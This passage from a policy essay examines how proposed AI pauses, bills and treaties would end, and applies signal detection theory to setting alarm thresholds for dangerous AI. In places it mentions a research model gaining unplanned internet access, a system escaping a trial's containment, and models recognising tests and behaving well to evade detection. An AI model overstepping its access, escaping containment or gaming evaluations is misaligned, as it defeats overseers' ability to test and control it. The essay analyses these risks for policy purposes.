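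The European Union's AI Act is harder to undo because changing it requires a new law, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring. Many of these duties were to begin in August 2026, and the proposal allowed delays until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Companies had complained about the burden, and the technical standards they needed were late. The main duties for developers of general-purpose models had already begun in August 2025, and the proposal left them largely in place. The proposed delays are therefore better evidence of commercial pressure on the Act as a whole than of a retreat on frontier AI.

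On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, 19 days later, but the government can still issue another such order. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this order and similar government actions amount to a licensing system in practice. In early November, according to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about its framework for testing models. Without that information, outsiders can hardly judge whether a restriction is still justified.

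OpenAI's pauses were just as short. Axios reported on 18 August 2026 that the company would stop some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes changes made before and after the restart. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

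These pauses are some evidence that a developer can stop, fix a known fault and resume. They provide little evidence about a pause of several years, which would need laws, inspectors and rivals' consent, and would have to last until someone answered questions that are still open. The AI record so far gives more reason to expect restrictions to collapse early than to become permanent, but it includes no strict restriction on the whole industry.

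### How the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would end

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban, in September 2026. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

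*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a pause on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its treaty proposal cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed that training level by 2025, starting with GPT-4, so the pause would cover essentially every frontier developer.

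This condition avoids Barnett's problem of proof because it concerns staff and rules, and governments know how to hire people and write regulations. But the department could meet it without learning anything about whether alignment is hard. A president who disliked the pause could fill the posts quickly and issue weak rules, while one who liked it could leave posts empty. Vacancies left the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, with too few members to decide cases from January 2017 to March 2022.

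The permanent ban might also keep much of the pause in force. A summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks, a much lower threshold than far exceeding it. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill bans any system with even one of six "precursor" traits, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors said in September that existing models can automate research, so today's frontier models might remain illegal after the pause had officially ended.

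The libertarian magazine Reason opposes the bill, but its objection is sound if the bill means what it appears to say. The bill would also forbid people to possess such systems, so unless the department made exceptions, researchers could not study them to find out whether the danger had passed. Casar has since called for a narrower bill against AI that builds better AI, but when an interviewer asked how that ban would work, he pointed to the larger bill.

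Congress could repeal a permanent ban at any time, but only by passing another law. An earlier bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would impose a moratorium on building AI data centres until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation that expressly ended it, according to Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. If Congress could not agree on such legislation, the moratorium would continue, even if most members thought it had served its purpose.

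### How the proposed treaties would end

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* to accompany their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The treaty would ban superintelligence without setting a time limit or a condition for ending the ban. Bostrom finds this odd, because Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

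Some of the treaty's limits would be fairly easy to change. A majority of its 15-member Executive Council could approve new limits on training runs, and two thirds could allow larger runs for purposes such as medicine or safety evaluations. The treaty's agency would test permitted models to help decide whether the limits needed revision, so governments could relax the rules in small steps as they learned more.

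Changing the purpose of the ban would be much harder. Every member country would have to accept any amendment to the main text. If each of 100 members had an independent 99% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them would agree is only 37%. Their decisions would not be independent, because governments bargain with one another, but bargaining also gives each government a reason to hold out for something in return. A country behind in AI might refuse because lifting the ban would help its rivals most.

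The draft treaty's review conference every three years would not solve this problem, because the ban would continue whatever the conference discussed. Withdrawing would not give a country a legal way to resume development either. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but Yudkowsky and Soares's terms would first require it to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making them. Other countries could still use force against it if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

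In the later version by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China. MIRI explains that these two could amend the agreement by consensus, so they could end it whenever both wanted to. This reduces the risk that the restrictions become permanent, but everyone else would depend on the judgement of two governments that might both be eager to resume development. The agreement keeps the reviews every three years and the 12 months' notice. The same report discusses possible conditions for lifting the restrictions, but MIRI's summary of the fifteen articles mentions none.

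Treaties of unlimited duration can also end. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer follow the treaty's limits. A superpower that left an AI treaty might refuse to hand over its chips. The ban could then last too long in the countries that obeyed it while failing to stop the ones that mattered most.

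### Choosing how a pause should end

The simplest safeguard against permanence is an expiry date, because the restriction then ends if politicians can't agree to keep it. The US ban on many semi-automatic weapons had a ten-year limit and lapsed in 2004 when Congress did not renew it. But an expiry date doesn't guarantee that a restriction will end. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, took effect in 1970 with a decision about its future due after 25 years, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

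| Design | If nobody acts | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | The restriction ends | It ends while the danger remains |
| Review clause | The restriction continues | Reviews take place but change nothing |
| Trigger tied to tests | It depends on the results | Nobody can pass the tests, or a dangerous system does |
| Outright ban | The restriction continues | It outlives its reason |

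Only the test-based design links the end of a pause directly to what people have learned. It works best when developers can meet the condition through their own efforts, as aircraft makers can with a noise limit. A limit on computing power is more like the old limit on speed, because a model that exceeded it would break the rule even if it passed every safety test. But nobody yet has a measure of alignment as reliable as a noise meter, and some models can detect when people are testing them. The condition for lifting a pause would therefore have to require less than proof of alignment but more than good behaviour in tests that a model could recognise.

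The worked example helps with the choice between these designs if it includes the chance, s, that a pause collapses before people have learned anything. They would then have lost 5 by waiting and would launch blind, for a value of 75. With both kinds of failure, waiting is worth

83 − 48q − 8s

Suppose q is 8% and s is 5% without an expiry date. Waiting is then worth about 78.8, less than the 80 from launching immediately. If an expiry date cut q to 2% but raised s to 20%, waiting would be worth about 80.4. The pause would then be worthwhile, even though it would be four times as likely to end too soon.

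That result depends on the low risk of catastrophe in the example:

| Chance that a launch would be catastrophic | Loss if a safe system stays banned, averaged over all cases | Loss if the pause collapses early |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 48 | 8 |
| 40% | 36 | 16 |
| 60% | 24 | 24 |

If the probability that alignment is hard is 20%, a permanent pause is six times as bad as one that collapses early, but at 60% they are equally bad. People who think alignment is probably easy should therefore insist on an expiry date, while those who think it is probably hard have good reason to make a pause difficult to end. A possible compromise is a pause of two or three years that legislators can renew only by voting again after independent testers publish their findings. Without enough money for research and testing, legislators would have no better evidence at each renewal.

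## How sensitive an alarm should be

A pause that starts or ends based on test results needs a pass mark. If the mark is too strict, regulators hold back safe AI systems, and if it is too lax, they let dangerous ones through. Engineers and psychologists have studied the same trade-off in smoke alarms and in the body's defences, and the best setting is often one that gives mostly false alarms.

### Why a good alarm is often wrong

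A smoke detector can't always distinguish burnt toast from a house fire. Johnson and colleagues (2013) explain that manufacturers make it very sensitive because a needless alarm does far less harm than silence during a real fire. The evolutionary psychiatrist Randolph Nesse calls this the smoke detector principle, and uses it to explain why people often cough, vomit or panic when nothing threatens them. A well-designed defence gives many false alarms when the evidence is unclear, a response does little harm and a missed danger does serious harm.

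In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) imagines an animal that hears a noise and doesn't know whether a lion made it. Running away uses 100 calories, and an attack would do harm equivalent to losing 10,000. If running gives complete protection, the animal should run whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. For noises at the 1% limit, 99% of escapes will be false alarms. Nesse applies that figure to all the animal's escapes, but the overall share is lower because the animal will also run from noises that are much more likely to come from a lion.

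In a fuller example from Nesse's *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* (2005), the danger does 1,000 times as much harm as the response and is present in 10% of cases. The animal's senses separate danger from harmless noise fairly well. Under the best rule, the animal runs from 99.96% of dangers and 91% of harmless noises, so 89% of its escapes are false alarms.

Nesse's own figures suggest that sharper senses would improve things by more than the "only a little" he describes. If the animal could separate the two kinds of noise twice as well, it would still catch 99.93% of dangers but run from only about 21% of harmless noises.

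Some defences, such as fever, vary in strength. When it is unclear how strong a response is needed, slightly too much is often safer than slightly too little. But a very high fever can cause seizures, and severe diarrhoea can kill through dehydration, so with these defences slightly too little is safer. Restraint on AI is similar if strict enforcement could itself lead to a catastrophe.

Even when a precaution is only a small burden each time, the total burden can exceed the benefit. Many towns forbid parking beside fire hydrants, although the chance that firefighters will need a particular hydrant on a given day is below one in 100,000. Nesse suspects that towns would be safer if they charged for parking there and gave the money to the fire department.

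### Cautious action without distorted belief

In *Error Management Theory*, Haselton and Buss (2000) apply similar reasoning to human judgement. They propose that if one kind of error repeatedly harmed our ancestors' reproduction more than the opposite error, natural selection biased people towards the less harmful one.

*The Paranoid Optimist* (Haselton and Nettle, 2006) illustrates this with a person who sees something that could be a snake or a stick. Sticks are nine times as common, and stepping away from one wastes a little energy. If overlooking a snake is 50 times as bad as stepping away from a stick, the person should step away even when a stick is five times as likely as a snake to look like what they see. Because sticks are also more common, the chance that the object is a snake is then only about 2%. People should instead be too optimistic when they would lose little by trying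 something and a great deal by missing an opportunity.

Haselton and Buss tested the theory on dating. They argued that ancestral men lost more by overlooking a woman's sexual interest than by wrongly assuming it, and predicted that men today would overestimate it. They also argued that ancestral women lost more by trusting a man who would leave than by doubting one who would stay, and predicted that women today would underestimate men's commitment.

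In the second study, 289 undergraduates answered questionnaires on a scale from −3 to +3. For situations such as a woman smiling at a man throughout a party, men rated women's sexual interest at 0.12 on average, which was higher than women's ratings of other women (−0.34) and of themselves (−1.69). Women rated men's willingness to commit at −1.27, which was lower than men's ratings of other men (−0.99) and of themselves (0.55).

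Men also rated their sisters' sexual interest much lower than other women's, at −1.03 against 0.02. Haselton and Buss had predicted this, since men had no reproductive reason to overestimate a sister's interest. But they had not predicted that women would also rate their brothers far lower than other men, so people may simply think differently about their siblings. The study also did not directly measure anyone's real interest. The gap between women's ratings of themselves and of other women was larger than the gap between men's ratings of women and women's ratings of other women.

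McKay and Efferson (2010) object in *The Subtleties of Error Management* that such findings often show biased behaviour without showing biased beliefs. They imagine the actor George Clooney in a bar, where a missed opportunity is so much worse for him than a slap in the face that he approaches any woman with more than a 1% chance of being interested. If he knows that exactly 2% of women are interested, he approaches all of them and 98% turn him down, even though his beliefs are accurate.

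People generally do best if they estimate the danger as accurately as they can and then, when they act, allow for the fact that one kind of error can be worse than the other. McKay and Efferson accept that distorted beliefs could be useful if something prevents people from forming accurate ones, for instance if doing so would take the brain too much energy. They say error management theory needs this extra assumption, and that Haselton and Nettle do not mention it.

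For AI policy, the objection means that regulators should not exaggerate the danger to be on the safe side. Suppose a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, so the break-even probability is 1%. A regulator who thinks alignment has a 0.4% chance of being hard should let developers proceed. If she triples her estimate to 1.2% as a precaution, she will stop them, because she has counted the harm of a miss twice, once in the threshold and again in her estimate.

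### Where to set the threshold

Signal detection theory gives an exact rule for setting an alarm. Kaivanto, whose account of the precautionary principle appeared earlier, applies it to AI regulation. A regulator's tests produce a score, and a higher score is stronger evidence of danger. The regulator raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. An alarm is a hit if the system is dangerous and a false alarm if it is safe.

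Scores vary by chance, so some safe systems score higher than some dangerous ones. In the simplest version, each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the average is 0 for safe systems and d′ for dangerous ones. d′, called the discriminability, measures how well the tests separate the two groups. When d′ is 0, the tests can't distinguish them at all. When it is 1, the scores overlap heavily, and when it is 3, they overlap only a little.

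A dangerous system is e^(d′x − d′²/2) times as likely as a safe one to get a particular score x. The regulator should raise an alarm when

P(hard) × e^(d′x − d′²/2) × miss cost > P(easy) × false-alarm cost

This is the break-even rule, applied to the probability after the test. Solving for x gives the best threshold:

threshold = [ln(false-alarm cost / miss cost) + ln(P(easy)/P(hard))]/d′ + d′/2

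Suppose a miss is 100 times as costly as a false alarm, and alignment has a 10% chance of being hard. The first logarithm is −4.6 and the second is 2.2, so the sum in the brackets is −2.4. The last column of this table shows the average loss per case, counting a false alarm as 1:

| d′ | Best threshold | Safe cases that raise an alarm | Dangerous cases caught | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
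| 0 | None (always raise an alarm) | 100% | 100% | 0.90 |
| 1 | −1.9 | 97% | 99.8% | 0.89 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 58% | 98.6% | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 24% | 98.9% | 0.33 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 8% | 99.5% | 0.12 |

With a d′ of 1, the regulator has to stop nearly every system to catch almost all the dangerous ones. The tests then reduce the average loss by less than 1%. No other threshold would do better, so only better tests can reduce the loss further. With a d′ of 3, the regulator catches about 99% of dangerous systems and lets three quarters of the safe ones through.

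Better tests also reduce disagreement between regulators who agree to use them, even if they never settle how likely alignment is to be hard. Suppose a second regulator puts that chance at 1% instead of 10%. With a d′ of 1, her threshold is 0.5 and the first regulator's is −1.9, so they disagree about 66% of safe systems. With a d′ of 3, their thresholds are 1.5 and 0.7, and they disagree about only 18%.

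Many scientists call a result significant only if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. A regulator who used this convention would set the threshold at 1.6 and, with a d′ of 1, miss 74% of dangerous systems. In the example, the average loss would be more than eight times as high as with the best threshold. Kaivanto describes the precautionary principle as a patch for this mismatch between science's fixed standards and policymakers' needs. Demanding statistically significant evidence of danger before acting therefore treats false alarms as the worse error.

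### Red, amber and green

Sometimes the costs are so unequal that almost no test result could change the decision. Kaivanto divides decisions into three zones. In the red zone, the best threshold is so low that practically any score would raise an alarm, so the regulator should intervene without waiting for more tests. In the green zone, the best threshold is so high that practically no score would raise an alarm, so the regulator should allow the technology. In the amber zone between them, the evidence could still change the decision, so the regulator should wait and monitor.

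The size of the amber zone depends on how good the tests are. In Kaivanto's illustration, the red zone begins roughly where fewer than 0.4% of safe systems would escape an alarm, and the green zone where fewer than 0.4% of dangerous systems would raise one. If alignment has a 10% chance of being hard, the boundaries are:

| d′ | Red if a miss is at least this costly | Green if |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 times a false alarm | A miss is less than 9 times as costly as a false alarm |
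| 0.5 | About 40 times | A miss is at most about twice as costly as a false alarm |
| 1 | About 210 times | A false alarm is at least 2.6 times as costly as a miss |
| 2 | About 13,000 times | A false alarm is at least 165 times as costly |
| 3 | About 2.3 million times | A false alarm is at least 29,000 times as costly |

The amber zone disappears when the tests are useless, and Kaivanto uses this to explain polarisation. If people stop trusting scientists to tell safe AI from dangerous AI, each side relies on its own view of how bad each kind of mistake would be. One side then wants to remove every restriction, and the other wants to shut AI development down.

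People who trust the same tests can also end up in opposite zones. In Bostrom's choice between launching now and never launching, a false alarm takes 34 times as many years of life from people now alive as a miss does. With a d′ of 1, that puts the decision in the green zone. On the impersonal view, extinction could be 100 million times as bad as a ten-year delay, and the decision would stay in the red zone until d′ reached about 3.6.

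The boundaries depend on the 0.4% figure, which Kaivanto chose only as an illustration. The worked example with a d′ of 1 is classed as amber, but 97% of safe systems would raise an alarm, so a developer facing that regulator would hardly notice the difference from red.

Kaivanto says regulators must choose a specific intervention before estimating any costs, and must count the harm the intervention itself does. For example, when governments phased out CFCs, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, some replacements turned out to be toxic to laboratory animals. Some were also far more expensive, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries.

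Such side effects can change the threshold a great deal. Suppose restraint in the worked example also does as much harm as 5 false alarms, whether alignment is easy or hard. The harm from a false alarm then rises from 1 to 6, and the extra harm from a miss, compared with a correct alarm, falls from 100 to 95. With a d′ of 1, the share of safe systems that raise an alarm falls from 97% to 53%, and the share of dangerous systems caught falls from 99.8% to 86%.

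Kaivanto expects interest groups to dispute every number in the model, and offers the model more as a way to organise the argument than as a formula for regulators to follow. That is the right way to use it for alignment, because nobody has measured d′ for tests of very capable systems.

### Testing in a limited setting

A regulator can move a decision into the amber zone by making a miss less harmful. A regulatory sandbox does this by limiting the number of users in a supervised trial, which usually lasts about six months. The trial also gives the regulator better evidence about the product, which raises d′, and better estimates of how much harm each error would do.

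Suppose a trial reduces the harm from a miss from that of 100 false alarms to that of 5. With a d′ of 1, the regulator should then keep only 14% of safe products out of the trial, instead of 97%. It would let in 53% of dangerous ones, which is acceptable only because the trial limits the harm they can do. If the trial raises d′ to 3, the regulator can decide on a full release with the much better error rates in the first table.

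A regulatory sandbox works well when people know what the product is for. In May 2024, Britain's medicines regulator launched one called AI Airlock for AI medical devices intended for the National Health Service. The regulator can list the ways a device that reads scans might fail, estimate how many patients each failure would harm, and restrict the device to a few hospitals.

Kaivanto doubts that the same approach can cover general-purpose models. Some users will misuse a model by mistake, others deliberately, and criminals may take over careless users' accounts. People can combine a model with other tools, run some models on their own computers and take them across borders. Nobody can list all the uses, so nobody can estimate the cost of each error. Kaivanto concludes that if sandboxes can work for such models, they need a different theoretical basis.

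This is a good argument against calculating a single threshold for a general-purpose model. It is weaker against limited trials, since a regulator doesn't need a complete list of uses to know that a thousand supervised users will probably do less harm than a hundred million unsupervised ones. Misalignment is a more serious problem for trials, because a trial may not contain the system's actions, as the UK AISI hacking exercise showed. If a much more capable system could escape from a trial, failing to detect its misalignment would do as much harm inside the sandbox as outside.

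### How far the comparison with smoke alarms holds

Smoke alarms go off often, and a false alarm wastes a few minutes of a household's time. False alarms in different households are mostly unrelated, and everyone soon finds out whether there was a fire. OpenAI's short pauses in 2026 were somewhat similar, since the company restarted after days or weeks. A worldwide halt to frontier AI, however, would be rare and very costly, and governments might get only one chance to try it.

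The rule for setting the threshold applies even to a decision people face only once. If missing a danger would be bad enough, they can be right to act on a 5% chance of it. But repetition makes false alarms easy to accept, because a household can weigh hundreds of small interruptions against one fire. If the world halts AI once over a false alarm, people bear the whole loss, and there may be no later occasion when the same policy saves them. When restraint does this much harm, and false alarms may also make people less willing to heed later warnings, the smoke detector principle no longer favours a very sensitive alarm by default.

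The standard theory also treats each decision as separate. Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017), in *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, show that dropping this assumption can reverse the theory's conclusions. In their model, an animal forages to build up enough food reserves to reproduce, but dies if it forages while a predator is near. Hiding uses up its reserves, and it starves if they run out. When the chance of a predator rises from 5% to 20%, the animal should require stronger evidence before it hides, because hiding only postpones the danger and leaves it hungrier.

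A developer with a lead of a few months is in a similar position to the animal if it has to launch eventually. If it pauses for a month at every weak warning, it may have no lead left when strong evidence appears. The result does not apply to a pause in which researchers make the launch safer, because the animal's hiding does not reduce the number of predators. The two cases also differ because an animal has to eat, while people can survive without superintelligence.

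Feedback is the most important difference. Nesse explains that animals adjust their defences with experience, becoming calmer when a warning sign repeatedly proves harmless and more nervous after a narrow escape. This adjustment can go wrong in people who have a panic attack, who often react as though they had met a real danger, which makes another attack more likely. Officials could make the same mistake with AI if they took each pause as proof that there had been something to fear.

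Engineers can measure how well a smoke alarm works by lighting fires and burning toast. AI researchers can plant known faults in weaker models and count how many their tests find, but they have no very capable systems that they know to be safe or dangerous. They therefore can't measure d′, which is how well a test tells the two apart, for the systems that matter most.

Unlike smoke, an AI system may also change when it is being tested, because some models can tell testing from deployment. Suppose a regulator believes that d′ is 3 and sets the threshold at 0.7. If dangerous systems behave well enough during tests to lower their average score from 3 to 1, the regulator will catch 62% of them instead of 99%. The share of safe systems that raise an alarm will still be 24%, so the regulator won't be able to detect the change from false alarms.

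Some of the theory's advice survives these differences. A false alarm does not show that the threshold was wrong, and work on better tests can be worth more than arguments about where to put it. The threshold should also depend on what the alarm sets off. Suppose d′ is 2, alignment has a 10% chance of being hard, and regulators have three possible responses. The ratios here are invented, and compare the harm that a response would avert if the system is dangerous with its cost if the system is safe:

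| Response | Harm averted relative to cost | Threshold | Safe cases that trigger it | Dangerous cases that trigger it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra testing | 1,000 | −1.4 | 91% | Almost all |
| Delayed release | 100 | −0.2 | 58% | 99% |
| Halt to training | 10 | 0.9 | 17% | 85% |

With these figures, regulators would test nearly every system further but would need much stronger evidence to halt training. A system that scored 0.5 would get extra tests and a later release while its developer continued training.
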